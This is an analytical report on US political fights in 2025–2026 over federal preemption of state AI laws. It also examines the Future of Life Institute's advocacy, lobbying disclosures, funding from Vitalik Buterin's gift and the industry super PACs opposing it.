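In November 2025, while New York's RAISE Act was still waiting for Governor Hochul's decision, Republican leaders in the US House tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, the NDAA. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July to strike the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill.

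### The defense bill

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, pushed to include the ban in the NDAA. The Byrd rule does not apply to that bill, so he did not have to present the ban as a condition on broadband money. But he needed more votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats and at least seven Democrats would have had to help end debate. The plan depended on Democrats being unwilling to delay a defense bill over AI.

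In a letter of November 20, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged his Democratic colleagues to commit to opposing the NDAA (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

President Trump had endorsed preemption by then. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes him as saying that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. The endorsement came shortly after Nathan Leamer visited the White House, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund the organization Leamer runs. The timing suggests the visit mattered, but Trump had already praised the Blackburn–Cruz compromise in the summer and may not have needed much persuading.

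Scalise was not offering the federal standard that Trump asked for. Transformer pointed out that Scalise and Ted Cruz had now twice sought to override state laws without putting meaningful federal rules in their place. Opponents could therefore reuse the arguments that had worked in July.

On November 19 more than 200 organizations, including unions, civil rights groups and parents' groups, signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Two days later the California Attorney General (2025) wrote to object to "reported efforts" to limit state authority. A letter from 280 state lawmakers followed, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). Representative Matsui's office (2025) published a letter that a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers on November 26.

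The November 19 letter claimed that a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". As in the summer, this was overstated, because federal laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection would still have applied. The letter argued more convincingly that state officials would struggle to enforce even general laws without the transparency rules that preemption would remove.

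On December 2 Scalise conceded that the NDAA wasn't the "best place" for preemption, but he did not give up on the idea. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with the provision's removal. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which belonged to that coalition, but the opposition was clearly broad, ranging from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

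### FLI's part, and its October survey

FLI did not sign the November 19 letter, and it had not signed two of the three main coalition letters in the summer. Its known contribution was an appeal to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), a newsletter with more than 65,000 subscribers, gave American readers an online form for telling their representatives to oppose the provision. FLI did not report how many people used the form.

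Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, argued in a Time op-ed that airlines, drug companies and "your local sandwich shop" all had to meet basic safety standards, and that exempting AI companies would be "corporate welfare". He had made the same comparison in October to praise SB 53, where it fit badly. It worked better against preemption, because a frontier developer with no state or federal safety rules to follow would have been in an unusual position.

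FLI also told its readers that the public rejected preemption "by a 3-to-1 margin", without naming the poll. Its own survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025, asked mostly about the development and regulation of advanced AI rather than preemption. FLI published the results that October with its Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In the survey, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 73 percent wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5 percent favored fast development with little regulation.

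The 64 percent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions and people who would never accept it, so it shows broad caution more than support for a permanent ban. The figure also has little bearing on preemption, because someone who wants strict rules might want Congress to write them.

FLI's leaders soon made the result sound stronger. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre told an audience in January that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. Max Tegmark had been giving talks about "95% AI", meaning the useful tools that most people want. Both figures appear to come from subtracting the survey's 5 percent from 100. If so, they count undecided respondents as supporters of FLI's position.

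### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He gave several parts of the government work to do:

- The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered most onerous, and would withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.
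- Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission would look for ways to displace state rules under existing federal law.
- Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, would write recommendations for a law that Congress could pass.

The last item was necessary because the order could not override any state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but can override state law by order only with authority from the Constitution or Congress. Congress had given Trump no such authority over AI, and in the previous five months it had dropped two proposals to override state AI laws.

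The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law already violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. It could argue that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates companies that operate nationwide. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so it would be hard to attack on this ground. The task force seems to have a better chance with the argument NetChoice had made against the RAISE Act, that forcing companies to publish safety plans violates the First Amendment.

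Trump's order threatened more broadband money than the Senate's moratorium had. Cruz had offered states a share of $475 million in new money, while the order covered roughly $20 billion, what remained of the original broadband fund after states had paid to build networks. But Congress decides the conditions on federal grants, and it had created the fund to extend internet service, without mentioning AI. The Senate had also just voted to remove a very similar condition. Trump seems to have anticipated the problem, since he told the Commerce Department to withhold the money only as far as federal law allowed. A state might still give way, because a lawsuit takes time and its governor may not want to risk losing the money.

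Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and SB 53 took effect in January on schedule. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) therefore overstated the order's effect when they wrote, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that it had "neutered states' ability to regulate AI". Jones (2026), in *Statement*, a commentary for FLI, was more accurate in calling the order "fairly weak" without Congress.

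The White House can still put political pressure on states without winning in court, however. Jones also accused Sacks of working to kill a child-safety bill in Utah, although the White House had promised not to obstruct such laws. Legislators in Utah, a Republican state, have more reason than California's to worry about displeasing Trump.

### The White House goes back to Congress

Sacks and Kratsios's three-page recommendations came out on March 20, 2026. They covered seven subjects, including child protection, intellectual property, free speech and preemption, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. A speaker in a transcript published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) said they combined "very broad preemption" with "very little in the way of federal policy", and noted that they would have no effect unless Congress passed them.

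Two days later, FLI's Kleinman called the proposal "another handout to Big Tech" and said that a framework with "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails" was not a serious attempt to protect Americans. This wording leaves room for a deal. FLI had wanted national rules since 2023, and Kleinman did not rule out giving up state laws in exchange for strong national rules.

The commentary around his statement was less careful. Jones wrote that "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech", but some small AI companies and free-market think tanks also supported it. Jones also wrote that the Senate had rejected preemption 99 to 1, but senators had voted on only one badly designed version.

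FLI's attitude to Senator Marsha Blackburn shows how much the rules accompanying preemption mattered to it. *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes her discussion draft as the clearest example of how Congress could turn the administration's framework into a statute. Yet in May, FLI praised a "groundbreaking proposal" from Blackburn, apparently the same draft (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). FLI said the bill had won support across the ideological spectrum and did not mention its effect on state laws.

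### New Orleans and "Protect What's Human"

By then FLI was spending much more on the general public. From January 26 to 28, 2026, it held a private meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. These dates come from FLI's page for the event, but *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen 2026, The Verge) puts the meeting in "early January".

About 90 people came, and many did not know who else would be there. Tegmark had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen, and he had also invited one of them to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), FLI's event page, lists people from the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, union staff, clergy, and parents whose children had died. It also lists several familiar figures from the AI safety movement, including Malo Bourgon.

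FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Company researchers had helped write the principles from its 2017 Asilomar conference, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tended to dominate any room they were in. Leaving companies out made agreement easier, but it also meant nobody there had to explain how a company could comply with the new principles.

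The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published on March 4 with 33 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, Bannon, and the former national security adviser Susan Rice among the supporters. The Declaration's website later listed more than 900 people, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and 313 organizations.

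Much of the draft prepared for the meeting came from FLI's earlier proposals, including off-switches, liability for developers, labels on synthetic content, and duties of loyalty for AI that gives medical, legal or financial advice. One principle repeated the October statement's demand to prohibit superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Another called for criminal penalties for some executives, which FLI had not asked for in its main proposals to Congress.

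Getting a teachers' union and evangelical leaders to sign a prohibition on superintelligence was an achievement. But signers of the draft would agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so it is hard to know which ones a given organization would lobby for. The draft also had no principle on whether the states or Congress should regulate AI, though it did state that AI companies should not be exempt from regulatory oversight. This omission may have helped a very mixed group agree, but it left them without a common position on what to accept in return for preemption.

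FLI commissioned a poll to test the principles. According to FLI's summary, 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements on February 19 and 20. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83 percent. This method is usually better than asking whether people agree with a single statement, but only if a real opponent would make the opposing statement, and few AI executives would argue in public that humanity should lose control.

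The advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began on February 9, less than two weeks after the New Orleans meeting, so FLI must have planned most of it before the meeting. Both were part of an effort to build a "pro-human" movement, but the meeting's direct product was the Declaration.

FLI had said that it "could spend up to $8 million" on the campaign, though news reports such as *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) described it as "an $8 million advertising blitz". That maximum was about one and a half times the $5.3 million FLI spent on all its policy research, outreach and advocacy in 2024. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a six- or seven-figure sum in each, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026).

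FLI said it chose the states because several were considering AI laws. All five were also due to elect a US senator in November, four of them to replace a retiring senator. As a charity, FLI could not support or oppose any candidate, but it could make AI a subject they had to discuss. Its press release complained that everyday Americans' views were "missing from the 2026 election conversation". Tax law treats campaigning on ballot initiatives as lobbying, which a charity may do within limits, although Nguyen writes that FLI could not do it.

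The advertisement praised "the hands that built America" and said that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". The passages FLI quoted were about work and family and did not call for a particular law, whereas the June 2024 paper had made specific proposals on licensing thresholds and strict liability. FLI was now trying to create the public demand that such proposals had lacked, but a voter moved by the advertisement might just as easily want limits on children's chatbots or protection for factory jobs.

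In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had opposed preemption, told state agencies to work with FLI to develop training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

### Trump's second order

The administration's position shifted in the spring. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company did not release it broadly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI article, describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's security risks.

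In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing of powerful models before release. Aguirre called the idea "enormously encouraging" and asked for a review process "with real teeth". Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. On June 2 he signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

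Aguirre responded the next day in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). He called the order "an important step in the right direction" but said voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted mandatory review before deployment and government power to block any system that posed "an unacceptable national security risk".

This was FLI's earlier demand for licensing in a form better suited to a Republican White House. In 2024 FLI had wanted developers to prove that a model was safe and would bring a net public benefit. Aguirre now asked only for a veto on national security grounds, which a regulator could apply much more easily. He did not mention state laws, although the administration was still trying to override them.

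### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had led the House task force that recommended small steps in 2024. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, says the two wanted comments before formally introducing the bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that policy for such a transformative technology would last only if "written by both parties".

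Unlike Scalise and Cruz, they offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. The largest frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

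These duties are stricter for frontier developers in some respects than the state laws they would displace. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an outside audit. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a company that ignored the federal law for a year could owe $365 million. Bullock considered the proposal the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but still "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws.

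The disagreement was largely over what counts as "development." In a June 16 letter to Congress, hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers warned that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" protecting children, workers, artists and consumers. If a state required chatbots to avoid encouraging self-harm, a company might comply by adding a filter to its product, or it might have to retrain the model. If it had to retrain the model, its lawyers could argue that the state was regulating development. Careful drafting could settle many such cases, for instance by exempting from preemption any law that applies to a product offered to consumers.

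Other opponents rejected the exchange altogether. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) agreed that the draft had worthwhile provisions, including transparency for the largest developers, but said that Congress could pass those on their own merits. Congress had been free to do so since 2023 and had not, and some Republicans would support safety rules only in return for preemption.

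Trahan's party did not join her in supporting the draft. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, opposed it on the day of its release and said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Industry groups also objected. Still, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

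FLI's position on the draft is unclear. The draft was hard to judge by the test Kleinman had set in March, because it combined preemption with real guardrails. Those guardrails included audits and incident reports, but not the power to block a release, which Aguirre had asked for the day before.

A Senate draft reported in September would go further. It would let the federal government block models and would impose a legal duty of care on developers, much like the one in California's SB 1047. FLI had wanted something close to the blocking power since 2023.

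If Congress offered such a law in exchange for preemption, FLI and its allies would have different amounts to lose. California and New York both removed or left out a ban on releasing dangerous models from their frontier laws, so FLI could trade those laws for a federal veto and gain much more than it lost. A parents' group or a musicians' union would get little from that veto and might lose state laws on chatbots or voice cloning. To defeat preemption twice, the coalition had only to agree that states should keep their powers. Its members would find it much harder to agree on what to accept in return for preemption.

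### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) said on November 5 that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in "both ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money.

Some evidence supports this. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. One political committee that backs supporters of AI and data-center rules won all six races in which it spent money.

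But the exit poll let voters name several major factors, and more of them named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) concluded in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. Their caution is more convincing than Kleinman's certainty, especially since the center also favors AI regulation and had reason to claim a victory. Democrats did well generally, so many candidates who supported AI rules would probably have won anyway.

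The data-center votes are also weak evidence of public opinion on frontier safety. A town can reject a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, even if residents have no opinion on whether the government should license models. Kleinman mentioned data centers, children's AI companions and lost jobs, but not superintelligence, the risk FLI has put at the center of its work.

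The results make a bare ban on state AI laws very unlikely in the next Congress, because Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. Maria Cantwell, who helped lead the fight against the moratorium in 2025, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee and has drafted her own AI framework. A strong safety law is still far from certain, because Democrats will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump, who still wants a single federal standard, can veto any bill that lets states write their own.

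## Lobbying spending, funding and the dispute over FLI's influence

FLI paid outside federal lobbyists roughly $360,000 in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid its outside lobbyists nearly three times as much. Critics are still right that FLI is one of the best-funded groups in AI policy, because most of its spending does not appear in lobbying reports.

### What counts as lobbying

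Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm has to register each client and report every quarter what the client paid it to influence Congress and senior federal officials. An organization that employs its own lobbyists files similar reports. The amounts are approximate. According to ProPublica, which republishes the filings, lobbyists round to the nearest $10,000 and need not disclose very small sums, and some organizations mistakenly include spending on state lobbying. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist, so policy staff can occasionally meet congressional aides without anyone reporting it.

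The Act covers direct contact with officials but not attempts to persuade the public. It also exempts published papers, testimony at hearings and answers to official requests for comments. FLI's June 2024 proposals to Congress and its March 2025 submission to the White House therefore did not count as lobbying, but a meeting with a senator's staff to discuss the proposals would have.

Tax law has its own definition of lobbying, which matters more to FLI because tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. A 501(c)(3) charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase that Congress never defined. Most charities can instead choose a fixed limit under section 501(h). This lets them spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying, calculated as 20 percent of their first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and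 5 percent of the rest. A charity reaches the $1 million maximum when its charitable spending reaches $17 million. FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, so under this option its growth to $46.2 million in 2025 would not have raised its lobbying limit.

A charity of FLI's size can spend no more than $250,000, a quarter of its total lobbying allowance, on "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular bill.

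| Activity | In federal lobbying reports? | Under the charity limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a senator's staff about a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Asking White House officials for an executive order | Yes | No |
| Lobbying California legislators for SB 1047 | No | Yes |
| Advertisement asking the public to call Congress about a bill | No | Yes, under the lower grassroots limit |
| Advertisement calling for AI rules in general | No | Usually not |
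| Unrestricted grant to another charity | No | Usually not |

These rules may help explain why FLI's 2026 advertisements were so vague. FLI could spend up to $8 million praising human work and calling for common-sense safety rules. If the same advertisements had told viewers to phone their senators about a named bill, a charity using the fixed limit would have spent more than thirty times its grassroots allowance. The full-page advertisement asking Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 probably did count as lobbying for tax purposes, but federal lobbying reports would not have included it.

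Charities report lobbying, as tax law defines it, on the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024), which has separate sections for those that chose the fixed limit on lobbying spending and those that did not. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarizes FLI's tax returns, omits that schedule.

### FLI's lobbyists

FLI had lobbyists in Washington well before the pause letter. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* names three people who lobbied for it on bills ranging from the 2021 appropriations act to the Senate's July 2023 Commerce, Justice and Science spending bill for 2024. Those spending bills fund NIST, and InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* describes FLI as lobbying for more safety research money and a stronger NIST framework for AI risk. ProPublica's list also includes the Supreme Court Security Funding Act, which became the CHIPS and Science Act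 of 2022.

One of the three lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators who organized the AI Insight Forums. FLI therefore had a connection to the organizers before they invited Max Tegmark, though Tegmark was prominent enough by then to be an obvious choice anyway.

More recently, FLI has used the law firm Dentons. Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying filings, puts the firm's reported total at about $450,000 through March 2026. Its list of recent reports covers five quarters, beginning in early 2025. If Dentons charged the same amount each quarter, FLI paid it $90,000 a quarter and $360,000 for 2025, which matches the figure usually given. But ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* has an entry that names some of the same lobbyists and begins with a third-quarter report, so Dentons may have started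 before 2025. In that case, part of the $450,000 belongs to an earlier year and the 2025 figure is too high. FLI's payments in 2023 and 2024 are less clear.

In February 2026 FLI took on another firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles.

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. FLI's $360,000 would be about 0.3 percent of that. The percentage is very rough, because Bloomberg Government counted the whole fee whenever a client's report mentioned AI or a related term, such as self-driving cars or smart glasses, even if the firm also lobbied on other subjects. It also left out what companies spend on their own staff lobbyists, which is a great deal for the largest technology companies.

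The total also includes organizations that did not oppose FLI. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million, mostly to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz is a better comparison because it fought several of the rules FLI wanted. It spent $1 million on outside lobbyists in 2025, more than three times what it spent in 2024.

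The industry also has far more lobbyists than FLI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that more than 3,500 lobbyists, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025. Congress.wiki lists only a handful for FLI.

### What the lobbying reports miss

FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, according to its audited accounts, which is about 16 times its estimated payments to Dentons. It said it might spend $8 million on the 2026 campaign, about 22 times those payments. Some of the 2025 money went to work outside the United States or on subjects other than legislation, but even a quarter of it would be about four times what FLI paid its lobbyists.

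FLI's grants are harder to assess. In 2024 it gave $250,000 in general support to Encode, the youth group formerly called Encode Justice. Encode sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and it was one of the four groups listed first on the June 2025 letter against the moratorium. FLI's own part in all three efforts was small, so the grant may have mattered more than anything FLI did under its own name. But Encode was already campaigning on AI before 2024, and the grant was not for a particular bill, so FLI deserves only some of the credit for Encode's work.

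FLI also gave $150,000 to Tarbell, which funds journalists who cover AI, including AI companies' lobbying, and $109,564 for research by the economist Anton Korinek. FLI adopted Korinek's blueprint for a national AI agency in April 2023. Korinek's grant came the following year and was for work on the economics of advanced AI, so it doesn't show that FLI paid for the blueprint, but it means he is no longer a wholly independent source of support for FLI's position.

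### The Buterin gift

Nearly all of FLI's money comes from one gift. In 2021, to gain publicity, the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent a huge quantity of unsolicited coins to Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, a much larger cryptocurrency. The coins' value then rose to over $1 billion, and Buterin gave about half of them to FLI. He expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million by selling them, according to CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest*. FLI raised roughly $500 million.

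Published figures for the gift differ because the coins lost value before FLI could sell them all. InfluenceWatch gives $665.8 million, which was apparently the coins' value when FLI received them. FLI's 2021 tax return shows a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. If the whole loss was on these coins, FLI ended up with about $542 million. Its total revenue in 2020 was $482,479.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show that its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022. That year, FLI made $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on investments. By the end of 2023 it had only $1.2 million, so someone who looked up its assets that year might have thought it was nearly out of money.

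Much of the gift seems to have gone to related organizations that now support FLI. In 2025 FLI received $45.2 million, 99 percent of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on both boards. FLI refers to the money it draws on as an endowment and leaves these transfers out when it describes its income to the public. Its 2024 annual report gives that year's income as about $85,000, while its tax return shows $21.1 million in contributions. Keeping an endowment in a separate foundation is not improper, but FLI could explain the arrangement much more clearly.

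FLI's accounts also name a related nonprofit called Future of Life Action and Research. The name suggests an advocacy organization that can lobby without the limits placed on charities, but the accounts don't give its tax status or purpose. It owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs at the end of 2025, so it probably wasn't doing much with FLI's staff then.

The endowment makes FLI unusually independent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, it accepts no money from governments, Big Tech or AI companies, including Anthropic, and Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI can offend nearly everyone without losing its funding, and it has no large body of members or donors who could stop that funding if they disliked its direction. This gives its five directors a great deal of freedom.

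One of those directors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. FLI says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. FLI has repeatedly called for a halt to frontier AI development, which would normally hurt an investor in Anthropic, so there is little sign that his investment has softened its positions.

### The case against FLI

In March 2024 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported on the $665 million gift and on FLI's place in a network of well-funded groups that were persuading governments to focus on extreme risks from AI. Many people in Washington first learned from the report how much money FLI had received.

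FLI has encouraged the belief that it is powerful, and critics who want to show that a rich group has captured AI policy can quote FLI's publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) said that FLI had "helped shape important legislation in both Europe and the US". The claim is plausible for Europe, where FLI had lobbied for years on the EU's AI Act, but much weaker for the United States, where Congress passed no general AI safety law. FLI's next annual report credited its campaign against deepfakes with an "instrumental role" in supporting efforts such as SB 1047, a bill that was not about deepfakes and that Newsom vetoed.

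Critics also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Researchers made this argument against the pause letter in 2023, and InfluenceWatch, run by the conservative Capital Research Center, repeats it, citing job losses as an example. Some of these critics also think the focus on distant dangers helps large technology companies, whose present power they consider the real threat.

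American lawmaking since 2023 offers little support for the crowding-out theory. Only one of Chuck Schumer's nine Insight Forums was devoted to catastrophic risk. Congress has since passed one AI law that places real duties on companies, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate deepfakes. By mid-2025, before California and New York enacted their frontier-model laws, states had nearly 100 AI laws, most of which dealt with ordinary harms such as deception and discrimination. FLI itself campaigned for deepfake laws alongside the National Organization for Women.

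Crowding out could still happen earlier, in what journalists cover or which experts legislators agree to meet, where it would be hard to detect. But if FLI had been steering Congress away from present harms, Congress would probably have passed at least one law on the risks FLI cared about most.

The philosopher Émile Torres accuses FLI of sharing an ideology, which Torres calls TESCREALism, whose followers hope to use AI to re-engineer humanity, achieve immortality and colonize the universe. In Torres's view, FLI wants the same future as the AI companies and disagrees with them only about how to get there safely. This fits some of Tegmark's earlier writing about life spreading through space. It fits FLI's recent politics much less well, since an organization eager to reach that future quickly would be unlikely to ask governments to prohibit superintelligence. Torres's theory also concerns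 FLI's motives, which don't determine whether independent audits are a good idea.

People in the industry also question the motives of those who warn about AI risk. Marc Andreessen wrote in a June 2023 essay that AI risk experts were "paid to be doomers", and Andrew Ng told the Senate that nonprofits invented dangers to raise money. FLI does pay people to work on AI risk, and an organization whose staff all believe in a danger may be slow to notice evidence against it. But the same reasoning applies much more strongly to Andreessen, whose firm has billions of dollars invested in technology companies. FLI's founders had also been worried about AI for years before the Buterin gift, and in those years its annual budget was never much above $3 million.

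### Buterin's own objections

Vitalik Buterin, who had donated to FLI, also criticized it. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* reports that he posted on X on March 13, 2026, to explain his relationship with FLI, saying he wanted to clear up speculation about it.

When Buterin made the gift, FLI had shown him a plan covering a broad range of existential risks. He now thought it had turned to cultural and political action, and he feared that large-scale political campaigning could have authoritarian results. He also worried that governments would start by restricting AI models to prevent biological attacks and end up banning open-source AI, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026). He prefers what he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure computer hardware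 and early pandemic detection, and making them freely available.

News reports disagree about whether he regretted the gift. CoinDesk's headline says he did, while MEXC's describes him as defending it.

Buterin was right that FLI had changed. By the time he wrote, it had launched a national advertising campaign and just published a declaration signed by Steve Bannon and a teachers' union. He was less accurate if he thought FLI had ever been mainly a research institute, since it was organizing open letters and campaigning against autonomous weapons long before 2021. In 2025, FLI still spent far more on grants than on marketing.

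His concern about open models has a solid basis in FLI's proposals. In 2024, FLI asked Congress to let auditors block publication of a model's weights, and in 2025 it asked the White House to apply export controls to the most dangerous open models. FLI would restrict only the most capable models, but if nobody updated the threshold, it would gradually cover ordinary software. Enforcement would also give officials a lot of power, especially if chips could report their location and shut down on command.

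FLI's best reply is that defensive technology would not solve the problem it worries about most, an AI system that can outwit the people defending against it. Better pandemic detection limits the damage from an engineered virus but does little against such a system. Unrestricted development could also concentrate power in whichever company builds one first. Buterin and FLI agree that the danger is serious but disagree mainly about whether to trust governments with the means to prevent it.

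The *Finances* page lists FLI's 2025 spending but takes no position on the dispute. It accurately calls Buterin's gift "unconditional", which means he can only try to persuade FLI to change course.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a month after the Senate struck the moratorium, AI investors and executives started a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had put in $50 million by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026).

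They copied Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars from the cryptocurrency industry in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI version as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

The super PAC Leading the Future works with Build American AI, a nonprofit run by Nathan Leamer. In November 2025, Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. That campaign is the closest industry counterpart to FLI's advertising campaign and has a similar budget. But FLI, as a charity, has no counterpart to Leading the Future.

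Other people who favored regulation started Public First a few months after Leading the Future, in order to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. FLI refuses donations from Anthropic and has asked governments for powers to stop the kind of development Anthropic's business depends on, though opponents who talk about "doomer" money tend to group FLI with Public First.

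The two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The $21.3 million exceeded FLI's total worldwide spending in 2024.

Bores lost the June primary to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. His loss does not show that the industry's spending decided the race. Public First's network spent money too, and the field was crowded, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*. Voters also had reasons unrelated to AI to choose between the candidates. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A losing candidate has an obvious reason to look for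 something positive in the result, but few voters would have heard of the RAISE Act if the industry had ignored him.

The contest may still have served as a warning. State legislators who hope to run for Congress now know that sponsoring a frontier-model bill can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

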